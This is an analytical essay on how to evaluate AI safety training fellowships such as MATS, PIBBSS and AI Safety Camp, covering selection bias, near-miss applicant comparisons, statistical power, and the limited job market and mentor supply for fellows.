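More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows now work for the company, and at least a third of the Center for AI Safety's philosophers were still publishing on AI safety two years later. Some of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship, and neither figure shows how many.

Answering this question requires comparing the fellows with similar people who did not take part. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety looked for such comparisons in what 17 training and fellowship programmes had published, including PIBBSS, MATS, ERA and the Anthropic fellowship, and found none. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, had relied on asking their participants about it.

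Most of the 17 also left out other basic information. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, two printed caveats next to their main figure, and one gave the full cost of each successful outcome. None had decided before a cohort began how it would measure success. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, says that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such a role or say how many graduates the figure covers.

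The audit covers only what programmes have published, and some may know more. It also provides little direct evidence about fellowships for outsiders, because PIBBSS is the only one of the 17 programmes that exists mainly to bring in academics from other disciplines. The audit did not include Refine, Iliad, GovAI or the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, but none of them appears to have published a comparison group either.

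### People who were already on their way

The people a fellowship selects differ from those it rejects, so their later careers reflect that difference as well as any effect the programme had. This is called selection bias. Suppose a fellowship has no effect on anyone and picks 20 of its 120 applicants for their ability and commitment. Twelve of the 20 would have gone into AI safety anyway, as would 15 of the 100 it rejected. A few years later, the organisers could truthfully report that 60% of their alumni work in the field, four times the rate among rejected applicants.

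The auditor's main example was MATS, where 30% of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argued that people keen enough to do months of unpaid research are also the most likely to have entered alignment without the program. Much of what MATS reports about alumni careers may therefore be explained by whom it admits.

That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid may still need the programme. A student might give up a summer's pay because they have no other way to get an experienced mentor.

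Alumni can't settle the question themselves. An analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey treats their accounts of the programme's effect as subjective, and the survey results as a whole as an upper bound, because engaged and successful people are more likely to reply. Chris Clay, who compiled over 600 profiles from nine fellowships, called the counterfactual effect "The Golden Egg" and publicly asked for someone to work on it. The auditor could not find anyone who had.

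### Fellows who had barely heard of AI safety

Selection bias should be a smaller problem when fellows were not already planning to work on AI safety. An ecologist who has never considered the subject would be unlikely to take it up on her own. If she is working on it three years after a fellowship, the fellowship probably deserves much of the credit. PIBBSS used roughly this reasoning when it estimated that it had made a significant counterfactual difference to 12 of its 20 fellows in 2022.

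However, only six of the 20 had almost no contact with AI risk beforehand, so at least half of those 12 had already heard of it. All of them had also answered an advertisement for a summer of research on it, which most ecologists would not have done. A few months after the fellowship ended, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI safety became much better known. Some of the fellows who knew little about it in the spring of 2022 would probably have come across it within a year or two, and a neuroscientist interested in intelligent behaviour would have been more likely than most people to follow it up.

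PIBBSS could check its estimate by finding out how many of the 12 now work on AI safety and comparing them with the about 20 people who reached the interview stage in 2022 but did not take part. It should leave out any who turned down an offer, since they may have been less interested. If ten of the fellows and two of the others now work on AI safety, the fellowship probably changed a lot of careers, though perhaps not 12. If the figures are ten and eight, it changed few, however little the fellows had known beforehand.

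PIBBSS could also ask future applicants to write down what they will do if they don't get in. Their answers would still be predictions, but gratitude for the fellowship wouldn't influence them.

### AI Safety Camp and ML4Good

AI Safety Camp, which organises group research projects, was the only programme in the audit to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Holton and Yagudin (2024), of the research firm Arb, looked up 101 participants from three online camps for *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Excluding work from their camp projects, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it. The researchers then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

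Such estimates can depend heavily on people who don't reply. In Holton and Yagudin's survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was not pivotal for anyone else, the share of all 249 people falls to 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, with a 70% probability that the true figure was in that range. If a camp of 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000, their estimate implies that each added researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

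The hypothetical fellowship described earlier added two researchers out of 20 fellows, which is at the top of the 5–10% range. PIBBSS's own estimate of 12 out of 20 is six times as high. PIBBSS is longer, more selective and much more expensive, so it may well have a larger effect on each person, but the organisers' impression is weak evidence for such a big difference.

The assessment still has no comparison group. Eight people began to publish after the camp, but they might have done so without it, since students who are interested in a subject often start publishing within a few years anyway. Excluding people with experience in related fields from the assessment is a sensible precaution for a camp that mostly attracts beginners. At PIBBSS, the same rule might exclude an established neuroscientist who would never have worked on AI safety otherwise, which is the kind of person the programme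 is trying to find.

The assessment was also not fully independent. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp, and the assessment cites Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp had produced. But Sam Holton, who led the investigation, had no connection with the camp. He had expected almost all the participants to be heading into the field already, and the number of clear exceptions surprised him.

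Soon after the audit appeared, ML4Good, which runs short training camps in AI safety, published its own impact assessment, which it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, and that it chose its measures before surveying alumni, though not before the camps. ML4Good also tries to estimate results for the people who didn't reply, which MATS did not do in its 2024 survey. It has no comparison group yet but aims to have one for its next cohort.

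### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Competitive programmes already have most of what they need for a better comparison. They reject far more applicants than they admit, usually after scoring them, and they keep the scores. Near-miss applicants, who scored just below the admission cutoff, are probably much like those who scored just above it.

Experienced researchers are not very good at predicting who will do well. The forum user LawrenceC collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On average the ratings hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had at first rated one of the two strongest performers only somewhat above average and the other below average. Scores can still separate very strong applicants from very weak ones, but a difference of one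 or two places in the ranking near the admission cutoff means little.

The evaluator first chooses an outcome. The auditor suggested working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Both can mostly be found on LinkedIn and in lists of papers, so the result doesn't depend on who answers a survey. The evaluator then takes the old admission scores and looks up the applicants on both sides of the cutoff.

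The simplest method is to compare applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. A regression discontinuity design also uses applicants further from the cutoff, by estimating how the outcome changes with the score and checking for a sudden jump at the cutoff.

For example, suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. Among rejected applicants, the share who later work in AI safety rises steadily from 10% at a score of 50 to 30% just below 70. Among those admitted, it rises steadily from 45% at 70 to 75% at 100. If scores are spread evenly, 60% of fellows and 20% of rejected applicants end up in the field. Most of this 40-point difference exists because the programme admitted stronger applicants. Applicants just below 70 are nearly the same as those at 70, but the share jumps from 30% to 45%, so the fellowship's effect on applicants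 near the cutoff is 15 percentage points.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff works only if nothing except the fellowship changes there. If an organiser raises a favourite's score from 69 to 71 to get them over the cutoff, the two groups differ in more than the fellowship, which spoils the comparison. The evaluator can check for this by comparing what both groups had done before they applied. Their earlier publications, for example, should show no jump at the cutoff.

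### What near-miss studies of research grants found

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this method to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The funder ranked the applicants and funded those above a strict cut-off. Bol and his colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who missed out.

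| Outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next grant, for mid-career researchers | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants just above the funding line had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those just below it, more than twice as much. Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ significantly in later funding, which supports the idea that the grant itself caused the gap. Winning had no such effect on publications or citations. Higher-ranked applicants published more, but they had also done so before the competition, and there was no jump at the line.

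So an early award can change a career without making the research measurably better, and a fellowship might do the same. If fellows get more AI safety jobs than applicants who were narrowly rejected, it could be because of what they learned or because employers recognise the fellowship's name.

The Dutch results also suggest that rejection itself discourages people. Those who narrowly missed out were much less likely to apply for the next grant, although most had not left academia or the country. If the winners had applied only as often as the losers, but had kept their own success rate per application, about 18% of them would have won it instead of 26%. About half the gap between the two groups therefore came from the losers applying less often. Similarly, a physicist who almost gets into PIBBSS might conclude that AI safety is not for her. Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants would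 then make the fellowship look good partly because it had discouraged people it rejected. PIBBSS could reduce the problem by telling near-miss applicants how close they came, as Bol and colleagues recommend to funders.

Effects can also differ a lot between programmes. The Research on Research Institute repeated the comparison with more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*). Early winners again did better later, mainly because they applied more often. But among applicants close to the funding line, 20% of winners won a later grant, compared with 18% of the rest, a much smaller gap than the 16 points in the Netherlands. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found that winners later brought in more research income but did not otherwise differ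 in academic output overall. However, women who won had more influence in their field than women who did not.

A good study of MATS would therefore not show whether PIBBSS works, especially as their fellows come from such different backgrounds.

### How many people a study would need

AI safety fellowships are small, so studies of them can detect only very large effects. Suppose 30% of near-miss applicants enter the field, and an evaluator compares 20 of them with 20 fellows. The evaluator wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. By the usual standard, a difference counts as detected if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

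If the true share among fellows is 70%, the standard error of the difference, or roughly how much chance tends to move it, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points.

For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 41 points. The study could therefore detect a rise from 30% to about 70%, but would be more likely to miss a smaller one. With 100 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 6.8 points, and the study could detect a rise from 30% to about 49%.

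| People in each group | Smallest rise from 30% that the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 20 | to about 70% |
| 73 | to about 52% |
| 100 | to about 49% |
| 160 | to about 45% |
| 350 | to about 40% |

Raising the share of fellows who enter AI safety from 30% to 45% would be an excellent result for a summer programme, adding three researchers for every 20 fellows. But a study comparing 20 fellows with 20 applicants who narrowly missed selection would have only about a one in six chance of detecting that increase, so failing to find an effect would not show that the programme had failed.

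Even the 73 or so people who had been through PIBBSS by July 2026 would be too few. Most of them were also not close to the cut-off, so comparing all of them with near-miss applicants would bring back some of the selection bias. A full regression discontinuity design needs even more people. If scores are spread evenly and the evaluator fits a straight line on each side, the estimated gap at the cut-off is about as precise as a simple comparison of a quarter as many people.

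Programmes for outsiders can detect slightly smaller effects, because fewer of their near-miss applicants are likely to enter the field anyway. If only 10% would, the smallest detectable rise falls from about 19 percentage points to about 15 with 100 people in each group, and from about 41 to about 36 with 20 in each group. A 36-point rise would still be a very large effect.

MATS could run a better comparison by itself. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. If 30% of those on the waiting list would enter the field without MATS, comparing the two groups could detect a rise to about 51% or higher. Combining several rounds could detect a much smaller rise. MATS has no single cutoff, because each mentor ranks their own applicants. An evaluator could instead count how many places each person ranked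 above or below their mentor's cutoff, much as Bol and colleagues did with separate grant competitions.

But people on a waiting list may get in later, and those who don't may reapply. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants (26%) said they had applied before. If a quarter of the near-miss group eventually took part and benefited as much as everyone else, a true effect of 20 points would look like 15. Others will join a different fellowship. The study would then measure how much better MATS is than the alternatives, which helps a funder choose between programmes but not decide whether to fund fellowships at all.

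The auditor proposed pooling data from several programmes to deal with small numbers. This would give a more reliable average but less information about each programme. It would suit MATS and similar programmes better than PIBBSS or Iliad, because their fellows are unusual and the average could hide their results. Programmes would also have to agree on what to count, and either get consent from past applicants or document a legitimate interest in using their data. For future rounds, a consent box on the application form would be enough.

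### Is it worth the time?

In his reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to recruit people who would never have entered the field otherwise. He pointed out that 10% of surveyed alumni thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. He also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

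Getting researchers into the field sooner can be worth a lot, particularly to people who expect very advanced AI soon. If only the next four years matter, a researcher who starts a year earlier gains a quarter of their useful career. But a programme should not count a year's head start as a whole extra career. The auditor answered that an effect on speed would be easier to study, because evaluators can measure the time from application to first job for both fellows and near-miss applicants.

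A commenter with experience in global health proposed that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round, which would give much stronger evidence than any survey. Kidd's second objection was that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and are much scarcer than good applicants, so giving them people they had not picked would waste their time and might drive them away. He also thought that every cohort mattered too much to risk a worse one, and that 6 to 18 months was a long time to wait for the results.

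These are good reasons for MATS not to hold a lottery among its top applicants. They do not apply to the auditor's proposal, which only requires someone to look up what past applicants are doing now. They are also weaker against a lottery for the last few places, because mentors could keep their first choices and leave only the decisions they find hardest to chance. Some research funders already use lotteries for borderline applications.

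The commenter worried that a programme could run such a study privately and publish it only if the results were good. To prevent this, the auditor recommended publishing the measures and the method before anyone sees the data. Whoever decides which jobs count as AI safety work should also not know who was a fellow. This matters for academics because it is often unclear whether a philosopher who writes one paper a year on AI has entered the field.

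Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had conducted several highly detailed investigations of MATS but never published them. He thought its staff might judge the programme better than outside evaluators, who would need a deep understanding of AI safety to know which outcomes matter. Julian Hazell, who worked at Open Philanthropy, writes in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that the return on these programmes surprised him when he examined the numbers.

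People who have seen private data keep paying for fellowships, which is somewhat reassuring. But outsiders can't tell whether that data includes a comparison group or only better versions of the published figures. Another commenter noted that a grant-maker's job is to find the best use for its money, which does not require estimating what each programme's participants would have done otherwise. The auditor asked Coefficient Giving to publish its work so that programmes could learn from one another. Kidd agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be best and said that MATS was updating its own analysis.

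### A few exceptional fellows

The most serious objection to near-miss studies is that they leave out the strongest participants. A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good wrote that the top three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together. The 15th and 16th applicants may be interchangeable, but comparing them reveals nothing about the top three, for whom organisers mainly run the programme.

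The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field anyway, so the programme may have little to do with how much they achieve. Its effect could be largest on applicants near the admission cutoff, and their results would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. The auditor accepted that these results would not settle whether a programme should exist at all.

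Which of them is right depends on how likely the best fellows are to enter the field anyway. Suppose each of the top three fellows is worth ten units to the field and each of the other 12 is worth two, for totals of 30 and 24. If the top three have an 80% chance of entering without the programme and the others have a 40% chance, the programme adds 6 units through the top three and about 14 through the rest, so the auditor would be right to look near the line. If the top three also have only a 40% chance, they account for 18 of the 32 units the programme adds, and a near-miss study would leave out most of the programme's value.

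The auditor's argument fits MATS better than PIBBSS. A brilliant computer science student already interested in alignment has several ways into the field, while a brilliant mathematician with a university post may never look for one. The PIBBSS organisers thought this was true of Yevgeny Liokumovich, who is now teaching a course on AI safety in Toronto. If a programme for outsiders depends on a few people like him, statistics will not reveal much about it, and a careful account of how each of them entered the field might reveal more. To be convincing, these accounts should come from somebody other than the organisers, and that person should choose which fellows to include before knowing how they turned out.

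### Screening for employers

Fellowships may also be useful because they are hard to get into. Several people pointed out that an employer with no time to assess hundreds of applicants can learn something from MATS having chosen one of them. The auditor agreed that this is a real service and suggested measuring it by asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. Selection by a fellowship could matter more for people from other disciplines, because an AI safety organisation may not know how to judge, for example, a biologist's papers on ant colonies.

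A near-miss study, however, could not distinguish this from the effect of training. Fellows would get more jobs than near-miss applicants even if they had learned nothing, just as the Dutch grant winners went on to win more money without publishing more. And if an employer with one vacancy and two equally good candidates chooses the fellow because of a line on their CV, the fellowship has helped the employer decide faster but has not added a researcher to the field.

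## Where alumni go and how many researchers the field can employ

AI safety may be producing more fellows than it has jobs for. Chris Clay compiled the largest public dataset on what fellows do next. He found 647 alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn, and estimates in *Where do AI safety fellows go* that they make up between a third and a half of all participants.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, the audit of 17 programmes described earlier, dates Clay's post to January 2024, which can't be right. MATS had taken only about 220 people by then, including a cohort still under way, yet Clay found 218 MATS profiles. A reader of his post also pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni. Clay probably collected the data in summer 2025 and published the post by February 2026.

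The post shows how many fellows took part in another fellowship, but not which employers hired each programme's fellows.

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
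| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The programmes' profiles add up to 665, so some people presumably appear under two of them.

Five of the 31 PIBBSS fellows had done an AI safety fellowship before. At the average rate it would have been four, a difference too small to mean anything. Although PIBBSS exists to bring in outsiders, these data give no sign that its fellows were newer to the field than other programmes' fellows. The true figures are probably higher for all of them, because people often leave shorter or less competitive programmes off their profiles.

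Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of fellows went on to do another fellowship. Some readers disagreed, and one compared a second fellowship to students doing several internships before they graduate. A neuroscientist who has to learn machine learning might well need six months instead of three. Another reader wondered how many people do a second fellowship mainly for the money. If many do, they may not have found a job.

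The 11.1% is also too low for people who have finished their fellowship, because Clay included current fellows, who have not yet had time to do another one. He doesn't say how many of the 647 were current fellows. If 100 were, the share among the others would be 13.2%.

Clay made a preliminary estimate that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, and that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked for the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He produced these numbers quickly, with AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety, and warned readers not to treat them as conclusions. People who have left the field also have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. If the profiles cover half of all alumni, and only half of the rest still work in AI safety, the true share is 65%, or 40% if none of the rest do.

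### More fellows than jobs

Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She seems to mean mainly technical research, since she separately guesses that several hundred people a year finish programmes in policy and governance. She has not published her method, but the programmes described in earlier sections would account for well under half of the total, so she is presumably also counting many shorter, remote or part-time ones.

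AI safety is a small field. A count from September 2025 put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 were in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other work. The count adds up estimated staff numbers at organisations that work on AI safety, so it misses many people who do so elsewhere. One academic researcher objected that it left out many Chinese groups and university researchers who don't call their work AI safety. It also includes some people who mostly work on other subjects. For example, it lists a Cambridge centre with 25 staff, one of whom thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

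If both numbers are roughly right, about two people will finish a fellowship in 2026 for every person who worked in the field in 2025. The field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Another year at that rate would create about 440 jobs. If 10% of the existing staff also left, there would be 550 openings, or about one for every four fellows. Some of those openings would go to people who had never done a fellowship, and many would not be research jobs.

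The 10% is an assumption. In a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, but people under strain may have been more likely to answer.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Clay's 80%. If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed, that would be 1,600 people, more than the whole field employed in 2025. The mismatch is probably partly because the field employs more than 1,100 people. Many fellows also return to a degree or continue on short grants, and some do another fellowship, so they don't need a job yet. Clay also chose fellowships he thought could lead directly to a job, and their alumni probably stay more often than people who did a short remote programme. But even if the field is twice as large as the count, it would have only about 1,100 openings a year on the same assumptions.

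An older essay, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued that organisations were rejecting too many able people and that the field needed new ones to employ them. Żurek guesses that founders start a few dozen organisations a year at most. If 20 new organisations each hired five people, that would add 100 jobs, which would be useful but would not reduce the shortage of jobs much.

The shortage of jobs also affects how much a successful placement is worth. As the audit points out, placing a fellow in a job adds to the field only if she would not have got it without the programme and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. The near-miss studies described in the previous section address only the first condition. Testing the second would require asking employers about their next-best candidate, and none of the 17 programmes has published such evidence. The closest evidence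 the auditor found came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering.

People from other disciplines could have an advantage when a job requires their expertise. An employer choosing among four recent computer science graduates for a research job loses little by hiring the second-best, but there may be no second candidate for a job that requires knowledge of both liability law and AI. However, most employers advertise jobs that people in the field already know are needed, and a physicist who applies for an interpretability job competes with computer scientists.

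### What employers told MATS

At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Most worked on technical AI safety, so the findings on governance rest on fewer interviews. The report on these interviews summarizes impressions and does not give the number of people who held each view.

The main complaint was a lack of experienced researchers to supervise everyone else. An organisation may have money for five more junior staff but nobody with time to guide them. So it hires only people who can work on their own almost immediately, and able beginners can't get in.

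Employers in this situation cannot risk a bad hire, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they know, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one complaint went, every professor says their students are brilliant. This is a serious problem for a biologist whose evidence of ability is a list of papers and references from three professors unknown in AI safety. A fellowship can solve it by giving her a mentor whose opinion employers trust.

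Some employers said they often can't tell from a three-month project whether someone is independent or just works well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Employers also liked the idea of having each fellow's mentor complete a standard evaluation of the fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence.

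The interviewees thought "research taste" was perhaps the most important and hardest to find of the skills in short supply. It is the ability to choose promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant advice. Technical employers also wanted people who could find their way around a large existing codebase. The leading AI companies have separate jobs for putting safety research into their products, but they fill these mostly with engineers they already employ, so someone who learned to program during a fellowship has little chance of getting one.

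In governance, the main thing candidates lacked was first-hand knowledge of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and the interviewees thought people could learn much of this only by working in government. A political scientist may know the institutions well from her research and still lack that experience.

### How AI raises the bar for beginners

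Some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. AI agents could now write entire features. Experienced engineers benefited most because they noticed when an agent had designed something badly and told it how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the bad design, and someone had to rewrite the code later.

The organisations thought they would need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. When interviewed, technical employers mostly wanted what MATS calls "iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. Most expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more routine experiments.

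A physicist who spends her summer learning to run standard experiments on language models is learning the work that AI is most likely to take over. If she has spent ten years deciding which experiments are worth running, that judgement may become more valuable as that happens, but it is uncertain how much of it she can use in AI safety. Someone who knows a good question in condensed matter physics may not recognise one in alignment, and research on the "pivot penalty" suggests that experience loses some of its value when people change subject.

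The forecast of falling demand for junior researchers could be wrong. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. Its impression was that the report's types of researcher still made sense but that demand had shifted towards connectors. The forecast is a little more credible because it goes against the interests of MATS, which mainly trains people early in their careers.

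### Should programmes recruit more professors?

Żurek reached a similar conclusion from a wider review of what organisations had published. She thinks the field is good at attracting young researchers but has too few people to mentor them. She still sees value in new programmes if they recruit more senior people or train people for jobs that organisations struggle to fill. One respondent to a survey of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk also wanted more effort to recruit experienced people, who could lead organisations and bring their own contacts. The respondent thought most AI safety fellowships worked as internship programmes for AI companies.

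This seems to favour programmes for postdocs and professors, such as the PIBBSS fellowship, over programmes for students. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* also invites experienced researchers from neighbouring fields. Żurek thinks research managers are especially hard to find and notes that they don't need to be great researchers themselves. Professors have chosen research topics, supervised students and raised money, and those who have seen several doctoral students through to a thesis have already done much of a research manager's job.

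AI safety is short of mentors who know the field, and a professor of ecology doesn't know it yet, so during the fellowship she takes up a mentor's time just as a student would. Suppose each mentor takes two fellows, so a cohort of 20 needs ten mentors for a summer. If two of the 20 later become mentors and each takes two fellows a summer for five years, they will have provided as much mentoring as their cohort used. Professors could probably start mentoring within a year or two, whereas most undergraduates would need much longer.

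Experienced people also have more to lose. A student who finds no job in AI safety can usually go back to the job market she left, but a lecturer who has resigned may never get another permanent post. She may also have children at school and a partner with a job. With perhaps one opening for every four fellows, a sensible lecturer would want a job offer before resigning.

The shortage of mentors is partly a matter of standards. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme, according to a comment from MATS in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. So plenty of people are willing to mentor, but MATS does not think most of them are good enough or useful enough to its programme. It might also turn down a professor who has only just moved into AI safety.

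The field also needs people for work other than research. Żurek found that organisations struggle to hire senior operations staff, people who run training programmes, and grant-makers. She cites an estimate that there are only 30 to 60 grant-makers in AI safety worldwide. Vacancies for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none of them meet the employer's expectations. Academics who have run a department or judged grant applications have some of the right experience, but most fellowships select and train people for research.

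### Working on AI safety from a university

An academic who keeps her university job avoids the shortage of jobs in AI safety. The university continues to pay her, and she doesn't take a position that another fellow could have filled. She still has to teach and sit on committees, but if she spends one day a week on AI safety and supervises two doctoral students who work on it full-time, the field gains the equivalent of 2.2 full-time researchers without having to employ any of them.

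She also becomes the kind of supervisor the field is short of. Her students can learn the subject over several years, and employers can trust her recommendations of her students once AI safety researchers know her work. The mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich's course in Toronto could introduce up to 60 students to AI safety in one term, more than PIBBSS admits in a year. Academics also review papers and edit journals, so they can help make it safe for younger colleagues to publish on AI safety, as the Center for AI Safety's philosophers tried to do with their special issue.

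Counts of alumni can easily miss academics who work on AI safety from an ordinary university post. A LinkedIn profile that says "assistant professor of mathematics" doesn't show whether that person works on AI safety, and GovAI's figure for alumni in longer-term governance roles may leave out a historian who now writes about AI treaties. A count of AI safety jobs could therefore understate the results of programmes that recruit academics, but counting everyone who stays at a university would overstate them, since some will have gone back to their old research. An evaluator would have to look at what alumni teach and publish and what their doctoral students work on.

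This route has limits. A junior academic needs papers that her department values, and she may have to wait years before she can choose her subject freely. Doctoral students also take years to finish, and those who then want to work at an AI safety organisation will face the same competition as everyone else. A university professor can't study a company's unreleased models without the company's permission. The route suits mathematics, philosophy and law better than research that needs access to the newest systems.

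### Who decides what counts as good work

Some social scientists object that AI safety is too closed a community to judge its own ideas well. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made this argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, in a study of the field's "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group decides what it knows. They argued that overlapping communities concerned with effective altruism and existential risk had formed a single community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Their examples included online forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions.

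Żurek believes that Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and that there are whole groups of projects it can't fund. Coefficient Giving has supported PIBBSS, MATS, the philosophy fellowship and the new mathematical institute in California. Mentors come largely from organisations within the field and often help choose the fellows, and employers then rely on those mentors' recommendations. A newcomer who thinks the field is asking the wrong questions may therefore need the approval of people who disagree with her at every stage, even if the funders and mentors don't intend this.

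People inside the field have made similar complaints. The summit survey's report described its respondents as "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety and existential risk. One researcher objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas that he thought represented about 30% of thinking on these subjects. The organisers accepted that the event favoured certain views but thought he exaggerated how much this had influenced the answers. The respondents gave estimates from 5% to 95% for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, but they could still have shared assumptions about which evidence matters.

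Żurek wrote in her review that, apart from the effective altruism community, there were almost no groups outside AI safety where organisations could find people with field-building experience. When a reader questioned this, she agreed that such people exist but said they were hard to find, partly because their job titles probably don't mention field-building. Another reader pointed out that the environmental, labour and social justice movements had been doing this work for decades, and asked whether the AI safety field was looking in the right places. PIBBSS had similar difficulty finding social scientists.

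Programmes try to recruit people with different ideas. According to the same comment on MATS's admissions, MATS uses a "research diversity metric" when it chooses mentors. The share of its scholars who seem likely to start new lines of research appears to have fallen over time, but their number has generally grown because the programme is larger and, the writer believes, because the metric brings in a wider range of mentors. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* mentions the fellows' range of disciplines, as do GovAI's reports on other cohorts.

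These answers only partly address the criticism. MATS itself decides which mentors are different enough to be interesting and good enough to accept, and it has not published how the metric works. A cohort of historians, lawyers and engineers can also agree on nearly everything that matters to AI safety, especially if the programme selected them for their commitment to it.

Fellows' publications are better evidence. Three of the Center for AI Safety's philosophers, Gallow, Harding and Kirk-Giannini, have criticised central assumptions of the field, and all three worked in university philosophy. An academic with a permanent post can publish a paper that AI safety funders dislike and keep their salary, while someone living on a six-month grant from one of those funders has to consider how the paper might affect their next application.
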